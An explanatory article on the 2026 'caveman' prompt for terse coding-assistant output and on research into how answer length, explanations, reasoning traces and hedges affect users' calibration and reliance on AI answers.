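# How terse, unpolished AI answers affect users' trust and accuracy

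## What terse output removes, and how calibrated trust is measured

Terse output is an answer that a language model keeps short because of its instructions or training. It usually lacks pleasantries, explanation and hedges, which are words that signal uncertainty ("probably", "I'm not sure"). In April 2026, the practice of telling the model to talk like a caveman spread among users of coding assistants, which are programs in which a language model reads, writes and runs code for a programmer. This is a much stronger request than asking a chatbot to be brief.

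People who make AI answers terse mostly want to save money or time. Whether terse answers also help them accept right answers and reject wrong ones is a separate question, as is whether terseness makes the model less accurate or less honest.

### The caveman prompt

Julius Brussee, a programmer in the Netherlands, published the best-known version on 4 April 2026 as an add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Two days later it had 3,849 stars (GitHub's form of bookmark), according to a project-page snapshot in Ecosyste.ms' *caveman* (2026). *I Tested The Viral Caveman Prompt On 100 Coding Tasks* (Cavaglione, 2026) put the figure at 40,000 before the end of the month, and Brussee's profile page later showed 100,000. It appealed to people partly as a joke, which Brussee has said it was meant to be, and partly as a way to cut costs. Model providers bill by the token, a fragment of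 text usually a little shorter than a word, and 404 Media's *Companies Are Making Claude and Codex Talk Like Cavemen* reported that companies had adopted the prompt to limit their AI spending. Brussee says its users include developers at OpenAI, Nvidia and GitHub.

Claude Marketplaces' *Caveman* (2026) reproduces the later version of the short instruction. The model must drop articles ("a", "an", "the"), filler ("just", "really", "basically"), pleasantries ("sure", "happy to") and hedging, under the rule "All technical substance stay. Only fluff die." It may use sentence fragments and should choose short synonyms over long ones, but it must leave code, technical terms and error messages unchanged.

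Take an ordinary household question: why is the Wi-Fi slow only in the bedroom? A model answering in its usual manner might write:

> That's a common annoyance, and usually easy to fix! The most likely cause is that your device is using the router's 5 GHz band, which is fast but passes through walls poorly. I'd try switching it to the 2.4 GHz band. If that doesn't help, the router may simply be too far away.

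With a caveman prompt in place, the same model might write:

> Device on 5 GHz band. Walls block it. Switch to 2.4 GHz.

The shorter answer cuts fifty-three words to twelve and keeps the main advice, but it drops "most likely", so a guess now reads as a diagnosis. It also replaces "passes through walls poorly" with the stronger "block" and omits that distance from the router could be the cause.

Brussee's own before-and-after pairs have the same problem. In one, the ordinary answer attributes a login fault to code that is "most likely" failing to check when a session expires, and offers to take a look. The caveman version states outright that the check uses the wrong comparison operator. Brussee's caption begins "Same fix", although the ordinary answer does not contain a fix yet.

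Brussee first advertised a cut of about 75% in tokens, and later conceded that this figure came from preliminary testing. The savings are much smaller on coding tasks, because most of what a coding assistant writes is code and commands. Cavaglione measured 14%, and JetBrains' *Does Speaking to Agents Like Cavemen Really Save 65% of Tokens?* (2026) measured 8.5%. Neither found a statistically detectable loss of task success. Both used programs to grade the models' work, and neither tested whether a person reading the terse version would have caught a mistake in it.

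### Five things that can go

The two Wi-Fi answers differ in at least five ways, any of which could change how a reader responds. In the table, only one of these changes at a time.

| What goes | What it is | The Wi-Fi answer with only this changed |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Padding that carries no content of its own | "Your device is probably using the 5 GHz band" replaces "The most likely cause is that your device is using…" |
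| Explanation | The reasons behind the answer | "Which is fast but passes through walls poorly" disappears |
| Hedges | Wording that signals uncertainty | "The cause is that your device is using…" |
| Warmth | Wording that signals friendliness and good intent | The opening sentence disappears |
| Polish | Correct grammar, complete sentences and tidy formatting | "Most likely cause: device using 5 GHz band, fast but bad through walls" |

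Telegraphic style leaves out articles, prepositions and other function words, as a telegram does. It makes caveman output look odd at first sight and changes the register, meaning the level of formality and the kind of language a text uses. Leaving out these words may affect the content least, since "Device on 5 GHz band" makes the same claim as the full sentence. Removing a hedge makes the claim stronger, which is worse if the uncertainty was justified.

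Caveman prompts differ in how much grammar, hedging and explanation they remove. PCWorld's *Claude users are teaching it to talk like a caveman. Here's why* (2026) quotes one from Reddit that mainly removes grammar ("No grammar filler (the, is, are, of)") and adds an order to be blunt. It doesn't mention explanations or hedges, though the order to be blunt may cover hedges. Awesome Copilot's *Caveman Mode*, an instruction for GitHub's coding assistant, allows one sentence per thought and no elaboration unless the user asks, so it cuts explanation first. Brussee's prompt explicitly names hedges and is meant to keep the substance of the explanation.

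How much terse output removes also depends on the question. When PCWorld's reporter asked for the basics of neural networks, a caveman variant cut the answer from 330 words to 50. It seems very unlikely that all 280 words were pleasantries, so most of the lost text was presumably explanation. A trial that compares "terse" with "normal" output therefore tests the removal of several things at once, and its result may not hold for a different combination.

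### The answer and the reasoning behind it

Before the final answer, many current models produce a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning in which they try out steps and correct themselves. Some products show it to the user, and others hide it or show only a summary.

In *Caveman*, a thread that the user tosh opened on Hacker News, Brussee wrote that the prompt targets only the final answer, "the visible completion", and "is not intended to reduce hidden reasoning / thinking tokens". Brussee also pointed out that Anthropic's own documentation links a larger thinking budget to better performance.

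The length of a model's reasoning and the length of its answer can vary independently. A model can reason for pages and then answer in six words. Coding assistants also often have a setting that lets developers reduce the reasoning without shortening the answer. JetBrains kept that setting on "low" both with and without the caveman prompt, so only the prompt differed between runs. A model with no separate reasoning stage can only work things out in its answer, so telling it to be brief shortens both.

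Coding assistants also write a running commentary between actions about what the model has just found, which file it plans to open and why. Users can see this commentary, and the caveman prompt shortens it. In Cavaglione's test, commentary made up 13.3% of the output without the prompt and 9.5% with it, and on one task the number of passages fell from twenty to two. Cavaglione advised individual users against the prompt partly because the commentary lets them see why the model is doing what it is doing. The finished code may be just as good, but the person who has to approve it has less information for judging it.

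### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's attitude towards a system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the user accepts, checks or rejects an answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and warn that people may rate a system highly just because it agrees with them, and may have to rely on a system they do not much trust. Lower trust scores for curt answers therefore would not show that users reject more answers, let alone that they reject the incorrect ones.

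Overreliance is accepting wrong answers, and underreliance is rejecting right ones. A change of style that reduces one can easily increase the other. For example, readers who become more suspicious of everything will catch more errors but also reject more good advice.

Records of real conversations show what users do, but not what they think of the answers. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to label what users did next in 489,283 exchanges with chatbots. In 368,644 of these, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation, and checked or challenged it 28.7% of the time. The rest count as accepting, which means only that the user carried on without a visible objection. Some may have doubted the answer privately, or looked it up in another window.

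Even in a laboratory, accepting advice does not always show that the advice had any influence. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that a match does not show reliance if the participant had already reached the same answer alone. Most experimenters therefore ask participants to commit to an answer before they see the advice, then let them change it. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did so. This procedure identifies people who gave up a right answer for a wrong one and people who let the advice correct them. It suits everyday chatbot use less well, because users often ask when they have no answer of their own. Rates of acceptance and rejection are probably a more natural measure there.

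### Calibration and discrimination

Whether users accept or reject an answer doesn't show how confident they are in it, but they can also estimate how likely it is to be right. Trust calibration is how closely these estimates match how often the answers are right. If users are well calibrated, about 70% of the answers they give 70% confidence are right.

The usual summary of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. Sort all N judgments into M bins by stated confidence, compare confidence with accuracy inside each bin, and average the gaps:

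$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here n_m is the number of judgments in bin m, acc_m is the share of answers in that bin that were right, and conf_m is the average confidence users stated for them. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

A user can have a low calibration error and still be unable to spot mistakes. If a model gets 80 out of 100 answers right, and a user who knows this gives every answer 80% confidence, the calibration error is zero, but the user has no idea which 20 answers are wrong.

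This user lacks discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Statisticians call this the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The first user scores 0.5, which is no better than chance. A second user who gives 60% confidence to every right answer and 50% to every wrong one has a perfect discrimination score of 1, but a large calibration error of 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.42.

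If a model hedges every answer equally, the hedges don't help readers tell which answers are shaky. Terse output that drops them might raise readers' confidence in every answer, which would change calibration but not discrimination. If the model hedges mostly where it is likely to be wrong, dropping the hedges removes a real clue. Biswas and Lin make the underlying distinction between hedging, which they treat as a way of communicating, and calibration.

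### Counting correct judgments

In the end a user has to do something with an answer. If every answer is either accepted or rejected, the share of correct judgments is

$$U = a\,p + (1-a)\,q$$

where a is the share of the model's answers that are right, p is the share of right answers that users accept, and q is the share of wrong answers that users reject. Underreliance is 1 − p and overreliance is 1 − q.

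Here is an example with invented numbers. Readers of style A accept nearly everything, and readers of style B are warier.

| | p | q | U when a = 0.80 | U when a = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style A | 0.95 | 0.20 | 80% | 65% |
| Style B | 0.85 | 0.50 | 78% | 71% |

The better style depends on how accurate the model is. Moving from A to B lowers users' accuracy by ten points on the right answers and raises it by thirty on the wrong ones, so B is better overall only if more than a quarter of the answers are wrong. At a = 0.75 the styles tie. Users distinguish right answers from wrong ones better with B at any model accuracy. For a yes-or-no judgment, the measure of discrimination is the average of p and q, which is 0.675 for B and 0.575 for A. Even so, A gives better overall results when the model is right 80% of the time.

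A reader who accepts every answer without reading it scores U = a. At 80% accuracy, that score equals style A's and beats style B's. Accepting everything scores higher as models improve, which is a reason to look at p and q as well as U. U also weights every judgment equally, even though accepting a wrong drug dose is much worse than doubting a right one.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, applied the same formula to real people. Their 240 participants judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from a model that was right on exactly 75% of the listings. Participants who saw only the model's verdict accepted 67.8% of the right advice and rejected 43.8% of the wrong advice, so U was 61.8%. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with an explanation for each. They accepted 77.4% of the right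 advice and rejected 35.4% of the wrong advice, so U was higher, at 66.9%.

The fuller display didn't improve discrimination, which is 0.56 in both groups when p and q are averaged. People who saw it agreed with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. This raised their accuracy because the model was right three times in four, so agreeing every time would have scored 75%.

How often users follow a model overall also isn't enough to tell whether their trust is calibrated. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a model that is right 66.7% of the time and users who follow it 66.7% of the time. Their decisions could be right in anything from 33.3% of cases, if they reject half of the right answers and accept all the wrong ones, to 100%.

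The used-car task had only two possible verdicts, so rejecting the wrong one meant reaching the right one. Most questions people ask a chatbot have more than two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong answer doesn't tell them the right one. Someone who rightly doubts the 5 GHz diagnosis has made a correct judgment, which U counts, but still has slow Wi-Fi in the bedroom. The longer answer at least mentioned another possible cause, the distance to the router.

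## Answer length and explanations

The longer Wi-Fi answer gives its reader more information to judge it by. It also looks more carefully thought out, whether or not it is. Extra words could help people judge an answer better, or they could just make people more confident in it. Most experiments find more confidence, trust or acceptance, and only a few find better judgment.

The longer answers in these experiments add explanation, and no experiment tests padding alone, so the results apply more to cutting reasons than to cutting filler words such as "just" and "really".

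### Longer explanations make people surer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports the most thorough test of answer length, though its three models are now years out of date. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions in a few words.

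The researchers also measured the model's confidence in each answer. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model gave to the option it picked. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability of "true". They then chose about 350 questions per model, spread from low confidence to high. This made the questions harder than usual. GPT-4o got 85% of a larger trivia sample right, but only 63% of the chosen questions. The other two models got 55% and 50%.

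The 301 participants lived in the United States, and most had no special knowledge of the subjects. Each saw 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. They did not see the model's confidence.

In the first experiment, 122 of the participants read the model's default explanations. The table compares participants' calibration error and discrimination with the model's. Its "matched" columns come from the second experiment.

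| | Calibration error: model | Readers, default | Readers, matched | Discrimination: model | Readers, default | Readers, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Chance is 0.5 for discrimination, so the readers did only slightly better than guessing. The models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better, so the models had usable information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the default explanations mostly didn't convey it. Steyvers and colleagues call these differences between readers and models the discrimination gap and the calibration gap. The discrimination gap was 0.14 to 0.19 for all three models. The calibration gap was about as large on the multiple-choice questions,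 where readers were mainly overconfident, but only 0.02 on the trivia questions.

The second experiment, with 179 other participants, varied the length of the responses. Explanations with no length limit had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. When told to use as few words as possible, the models wrote explanations with a median of 24 to 34 words. The shortest responses gave no reasons, only a sentence of about nine words such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The model chose its answer before writing any of this, so the length could not affect whether the answer was right.

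Readers were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and more confident with short ones than with none. The researchers report Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are if there is a real difference with how likely they are if there is none. The factor was 25 for long against short and over 100 for short against none. (These figures measure the strength of the evidence, and a small effect can have a large Bayes factor.)

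Up to a hundred extra words of explanation did not make readers better at telling which answers were wrong. Their discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 means the data are about four times as likely if length makes no difference as if it does.

One weakness is that both scores are lower than the first experiment's score of about 0.59, probably because the researchers also varied how sure each explanation sounded, regardless of how sure the model was. This gave every reader a strong cue unrelated to correctness, which may have hidden a small benefit of the longer text. The explanations were also uneven. One of the short ones begins by doubting that the answer is [A], as instructed, but then states that the correct answer is [D].

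That strong cue was the opening phrase, which was "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each step up raised readers' confidence, with a Bayes factor above 100 for every model. Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the phrase matched the model's real confidence. They kept only the existing judgments where the phrase happened to match, and the "matched" columns in the table show the results.

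Both measures improved for all three models. The researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence to get the best result from the same data, which somewhat exaggerates the improvement. For GPT-3.5, the average over all possible cut-offs was still better than the default explanations, with a discrimination of 0.649 and a calibration error of 0.203. A further experiment with 81 participants, in which the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, gave similar results.

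A statement of confidence takes about four words, so even a very terse answer can include one. The caveman prompt removes such statements by banning hedges, but a prompt for brevity alone might keep them.

Matched wording helped participants judge which of the model's answers to doubt, but it did not help them answer the multiple-choice questions, because they did not know what to choose instead. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

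Two other studies address length less directly. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), participants picked the more trustworthy of two responses, and many chose the objectively worse one when it was clearer, more detailed or more actionable. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found no sign that longer answers persuaded participants more. However, the main difference in length was only 21 words, and it came from tailoring the answers to the user, so the effects of length and tailoring are hard to separate.

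### A possible middle length

Readers may do best with a moderate amount of text, enough to examine but not so much that they stop examining it. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) predicted and found this in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, a small study of 24 working professionals.

Participants judged 15 outputs from OpenAI's GPT-5 on questions adapted from the Watson-Glaser test of critical thinking, which employers use to assess applicants. In one question, the model had to decide whether a statement about free speech and democracy depends on a particular assumption. Each output contained a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. Eight outputs were correct, and the researchers had planted errors in the other seven. The outputs were 42 to 150 words long, and the researchers afterwards divided them into short, medium and long thirds.

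| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 71.5% (53–85) | 81.1% (72–88) | 79.5% (54–93) |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 24.5% (13–42) | 54.2% (36–71) | 30.7% (17–49) |

The brackets show 95% confidence intervals. The two rows average 0.48 for short outputs, 0.68 for medium and 0.55 for long, so readers of the short outputs did no better than chance. If this result is right, it matters a lot for terse output, but it conflicts with the finding that length makes no difference to discrimination.

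There are good reasons to doubt this finding. The intervals are wide, and on wrong outputs the medium-length interval overlaps the other two. A bigger problem is that each question had only one output, at whatever length GPT-5 produced. The seven wrong outputs were split across three length groups, an average of two or three per group, so a couple of unusually obvious mistakes in the medium group could produce the whole pattern. The statistical analysis allows for some questions being harder than others, which widens the intervals, but it can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty when each question appears at only one length.

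The errors were also unusual because the researchers changed only the conclusion and left the reasoning intact, so each wrong output contradicted itself. One participant wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". Noticing that switch is a different skill from recognizing a bad argument. A model's own mistakes often follow smoothly from the reasoning it gives, without a contradiction that users could notice.

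Finally, even the shortest output had 42 words, more than the typical "as few words as possible" explanation in the experiments of Steyvers and colleagues and more than three times as many as the caveman Wi-Fi answer. The medium-length advantage is a reasonable hypothesis that would be easy to test properly. Friedman and colleagues suggest writing outputs of 50, 100 and 150 words with the same content. Randomly assigning which of the three lengths each person sees for each question would remove the main doubt.

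### Having an explanation at all

Shortening an explanation from 100 words to 30 is different from removing it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested removal with 308 people, using trivia questions that had two possible answers and that fewer than half of a pilot group had got right.

For each question, ChatGPT wrote one response defending the right answer and another defending the wrong one. The researchers then made copies of these responses with the explanation removed, and added three clickable sources to some responses. Every participant saw all eight combinations of right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without sources, and then gave their own answer.

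| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| With both | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by almost 5. The figures in the right-hand column are low mostly because the researchers chose questions that people tend to guess wrong, so the changes from row to row are more informative than the figures themselves.

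By these numbers, an explanation usually helps. It makes users' judgments 11 points more accurate when the model is right and 4.6 points less accurate when it is wrong, so it raises the overall share of correct judgments whenever the model is right more than about 30% of the time. Someone who mainly wants to catch errors would still prefer the bare answer to one with an explanation, and would prefer a bare answer with sources to both.

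The explanations seem to have influenced participants just by being present, and their quality did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the justification at 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. They were also more confident in their final answers after reading an explanation, by 0.71 points when the model was right and 0.55 when it was wrong. In written comments, 28 participants said they had gone against the model when it gave no explanation, and one complained that "one sentence answers felt incomplete".

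Sources were the only addition that improved the results in both columns on its own, and they add very little text. The improvement is a little surprising because 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. Participants were right 60.1% of the time when they clicked and 49.2% when they didn't, but that may be because careful people click more.

A second study suggests that what people read alongside an answer matters more than how much they read. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

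The group with explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, against 71.5% with the full article and 64.7% with the paragraphs. Overall accuracy was similar, at 80.8%, 85.7% and 83.1%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Similar totals can hide very different mistakes, though. Putting these averages into the formula for U gives approximate rates for each group:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
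|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 98% | 40% |

People with the AI explanation were also the fastest, taking about 25 seconds per correct judgment, compared with 46 seconds for people with the full article. The gap in caught errors was much larger for answers that summarised several points than for answers that gave a simple fact, such as a study's location.

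The set-up may exaggerate the harm. Irons and colleagues told the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes argued against those instead. They also told participants that "a different AI will check the answer", which makes a one-sided defence sound like an independent review. The study shows that explanations were a poor substitute for the source text, but it can't show that they were worse than no explanation, because no group saw the answer alone.

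### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

Researchers call a model's chain of thought a reasoning trace when a product shows it to users. Traces can be far longer than ordinary explanations, and they look like the work that produced the answer. It is doubtful whether they reflect the model's real reasoning, but readers may respond to them either way.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested five formats on 25 people each. The participants were high-school graduates who knew some physics, chemistry and mathematics but mostly could not solve the problems, which came from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each participant judged whether eight answers from DeepSeek R1 were correct, half of which were wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

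| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 45.8% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 46.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 49.0% | 56.2% |
| Explanation defending the answer | 74.0% | 42.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% | 60.4% |

According to the paper's abstract, traces and explanations defending the answer raise acceptance whether the answer is right or wrong. The paper's figures support this for explanations but not for traces. People who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers and the same share of wrong ones, so their judgment improved.

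Palod and colleagues recommend giving arguments for and against, and describe this as the only format that improved on the bare answer in both respects, although the summary also did, by less. Each figure is based on about 100 judgments, so a difference of under 14 points between two rows could easily be chance. Only the increases in accepted right answers from the trace and the one-sided explanation are about that large. Two-sided arguments are promising because they had the best rate of rejecting wrong answers, but 25 people per format is too few to establish their advantage.

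Participants were poor judges of whether a trace was useful. They judged answers correctly 55.8% of the time when they found the trace helpful, compared with 66.7% when they found it unhelpful. They also accepted the answer far more often when they found the trace helpful (86.7% compared with 35.6%).

A much larger preregistered study, *Explaining Too Much* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), got a less favourable result for traces. In it, 559 people worked on ten logic problems like those in American law school admission tests, with an AI assistant that was right on five of them. One group saw only the assistant's answers, one saw a full trace before the answer, and one saw a summary of the reasoning together with the answer.

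| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Own estimate of problems solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the AI, 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Discrimination | 0.586 | 0.562 | 0.587 |

The cleanest comparison is between the summary and the bare answer, because both groups used GPT-5. People who saw summaries trusted the assistant more, but they solved no more problems and were no better at telling which of their own answers were right. This last measure, discrimination, is based on how confident people were in their own answers after consulting the assistant. Removing the summary would have lowered these users' trust somewhat, with no other apparent effect.

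The full-trace group did worse, but the trace may not be the cause. GPT-5 did not reveal its full reasoning, so Fernandes and colleagues used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, for that group. They also hid the final answer behind a button so that people would read the trace first. The trace, the change of model and the button could each have lowered the scores. The researchers chose problems on which the two models scored the same, which rules out a difference in accuracy, but the models may still have differed in how clearly they wrote.

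About a tenth of the full-trace group described the traces as a burden. One participant called them "so incredibly long", and another, confused by the reasoning, asked the model to "dumb it down" and make it shorter. In the full-trace group, 35% said they mostly took their answers from the model, compared with 28% of those who saw summaries.

The two studies found different effects of full traces, perhaps partly because their participants differed in ability. People solving the logic problems outperformed the assistant in every group, so a long trace could have distracted them from their own reasoning. Most people facing the engineering problems had little to go on besides the trace. Palod and colleagues asked participants how well they knew each problem, and the results fit this explanation. When people said they knew the solution at once, they judged 80% of bare answers correctly but only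 64% of answers with a full trace. When they said they couldn't solve the problem, they judged 47% of bare answers correctly and 59% of those with a trace. These groups are small, and the first includes few problems, but the direction makes sense because beginners lack the knowledge that experts can use to check a terse answer.

### Length as a cue to correctness

Trusting longer answers more would be reasonable if they were more often right. The experiments on readers can't show whether they are. Steyvers and colleagues assigned length without regard to correctness, so relying on it could not help participants judge which answers were right. Outside the laboratory, a model's longer answers might be more or less accurate than its shorter ones.

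*Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) compared the lengths of right and wrong responses from 34 models to 169 multiple-choice radiology questions. The study had no human readers. When the models answered without assistance, the median length was 280 tokens for right responses and 256 for wrong ones. When every model first received a report of relevant medical evidence, the medians were 660 for right responses and 668 for wrong ones.

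The first difference is statistically significant but tiny, with a Cliff's delta of 0.04. This equals 0.52 on the scale used for discrimination. A reader who takes one right and one wrong response at random and picks the longer will choose the right one about 52% of the time. With the evidence report, picking the longer works slightly less than half the time. The models' own confidence scored about 0.75 on the same scale in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, though on different questions.

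This comparison pools all 34 models, from very small ones to some of the strongest then available, so wordy models that are often wrong could cancel out wordy models that are often right. A person who always uses the same model might therefore still learn something from an unusually long answer. The test was also narrow, since it used only multiple-choice radiology questions. Still, the result does not support reading length as a sign of care, and a user who switches to terse output probably loses little by giving up that cue.

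### Less persuasive, but harder to check

An answer without an explanation leaves out information that could help users spot an error. One question used by Kim and colleagues was whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The wrong response was "yes", but its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. That is roughly half, which contradicts the answer.

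Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves in this way. Participants accepted the answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% when it was consistent. Some of them did the sum and said so in their comments. Wrong answers with no explanation were accepted about 73% of the time, so acceptance was only slightly lower with a contradictory explanation than with none. The contradictions arose by accident, and the three questions they appeared in may have differed from the rest in other ways.

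In the same study, 71.4% of participants said they would probably ask a follow-up question after a right answer with no explanation, and 65.3% after a wrong one. When the answer included an explanation, both figures fell to about 28%. If people did ask as they said they would, a terse first answer might leave them better off, because they would get the explanation when they wanted it and would already have some doubt when they read it.

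Participants in the study could not ask for reasons, since each question came with a single fixed response. People may also ask less often than they say they will. In the real conversations that Biswas and Lin labelled, users let most checkable claims pass without a visible objection, though most of those answers presumably came with some explanation. None of these experiments tested whether people who receive a terse answer will ask for the reasons when they can.

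## Hedging and expressed uncertainty

A terse answer without reasons can still include a warning that it may be wrong, unless the prompt bans hedges as fluff, as the caveman prompt does. Some hedges are fluff, so whether a ban removes useful information depends on which answers the model would have hedged and whether readers act differently when they see a hedge.

### Informative and empty hedges

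The table gives two invented cases in which a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right and hedges 30 of its answers. The hedges fall mostly on mistakes in the first case and at random in the second.

| | Hedged answers that are right | Unhedged answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges mostly on mistakes | 6 of 30 (20%) | 64 of 70 (91%) |
| Hedges at random | 21 of 30 (70%) | 49 of 70 (70%) |

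The hedges in the first case are informative. A reader who accepts the unhedged answers and rejects the hedged ones makes 88 correct judgments, accepting 64 right answers and rejecting 24 wrong ones. If a prompt removes the hedges, the reader can't tell the two groups apart, and accepting every answer gives 70 correct judgments.

In the second case, the hedges don't indicate which answers are more likely to be wrong, so removing them loses no information. Removing them also helps readers who relied on them, because accepting the unhedged answers and rejecting the hedged ones gives only 58 correct judgments.

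Readers can also use hedges to decide which answers to check. In the first case, someone with time to check 30 answers would find 24 of the 30 mistakes by checking the hedged ones. Without the hedges, they would have to check about 80 answers at random to find as many. Even if hedged answers were right 60% of the time, so that accepting them was better than rejecting them, they would still be the first ones to check.

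Some hedges express politeness rather than uncertainty. "You might want to try restarting the router" is a polite way to say "restart the router". A ban on hedging removes these hedges along with the ones that indicate how likely the answer is to be right.

### Hedged answers to medical questions

Even empty hedges can change what readers do, as Kim, Liao and colleagues found in *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024). In the preregistered experiment, 404 people in the United States answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people could not answer offhand. One group worked without AI. The others saw replies from a fictional search assistant, which the researchers adapted from real Microsoft Copilot output. The assistant got half the questions wrong.

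For one group, every reply began with a plain "yes" or "no". For two others, half of the replies began with a hedge instead, which was in the first person for one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like") and impersonal for the other (such as "It's unclear, but it seems like"). The rest of the reply stayed the same. Everyone could search the internet, and those with the assistant could also open its sources.

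| | No hedges | First-person | Impersonal | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the assistant | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in its answers, 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | |
| Willingness to use it, 1 to 5 | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | |

(The 58.4% is how often people without the assistant happened to reach the same answer.)

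Compared with no hedges, first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference on all four measures, while impersonal hedges made none. The effect on trust was narrower than the last row suggests. People who saw first-person hedges were less keen to use the assistant, but their ratings of its competence and honesty in a separate questionnaire did not differ significantly. One of these participants called the assistant "very non-committal in its answers so I didn't feel I could trust it".

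The researchers chose at random which replies to hedge, so the hedges contained no information about which answers were wrong. Accuracy most likely improved because people checked more. In the first-person group, people reported using their own internet search for 34.1% of the hedged replies and 23.0% of the unhedged ones. People without the assistant searched for 92.9% of the questions and were the most accurate group.

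The hedges may also have made people warier in general. The first-person group answered 73.6% of questions correctly after an unhedged reply and 75.7% after a hedged one, compared with 63.9% for the group that never saw a hedge. The groups were made up of different people, so some of the gap could be chance.

When an assistant is wrong half the time, any kind of wariness looks helpful. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the assistant was right and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when it was wrong. With these changes, the formula for U shows that random first-person hedges help only if the model is right less than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the limit is about 57%. These rough figures come from an exploratory analysis and leave out any effect on unhedged replies, but they suggest that a fairly accurate model's hedges are worth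 keeping only if they fall on its mistakes.

### Hedges in real conversations

Laboratory participants know they are being studied and are paid for their attention. Biswas and Lin instead used records of real conversations to see what users did after hedged answers. In these records, "checking" means asking the assistant for evidence or confirmation, and "challenging" means disputing the answer or offering a correction.

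Users checked and challenged answers slightly more often, relative to accepting them, when the answers contained uncertainty wording. The ratio of checking to accepting was 1.10 times as high after these answers (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.14), and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.04 times as high (1.01 to 1.07). If users check 10 answers without uncertainty wording for every 100 they accept, a factor of 1.10 means that they check 11 with it. Partial refusals had a much stronger association, with factors of 1.83 for checking and 2.09 for challenging.

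In conversations that opened with a request for technical help, hedged answers went with users checking more (1.08) and challenging less (0.86). One possible reason is that a user has less to contradict when the assistant says the fault "may be" in a certain file. Another is that models hedge most at the start of troubleshooting, when users mostly have questions anyway.

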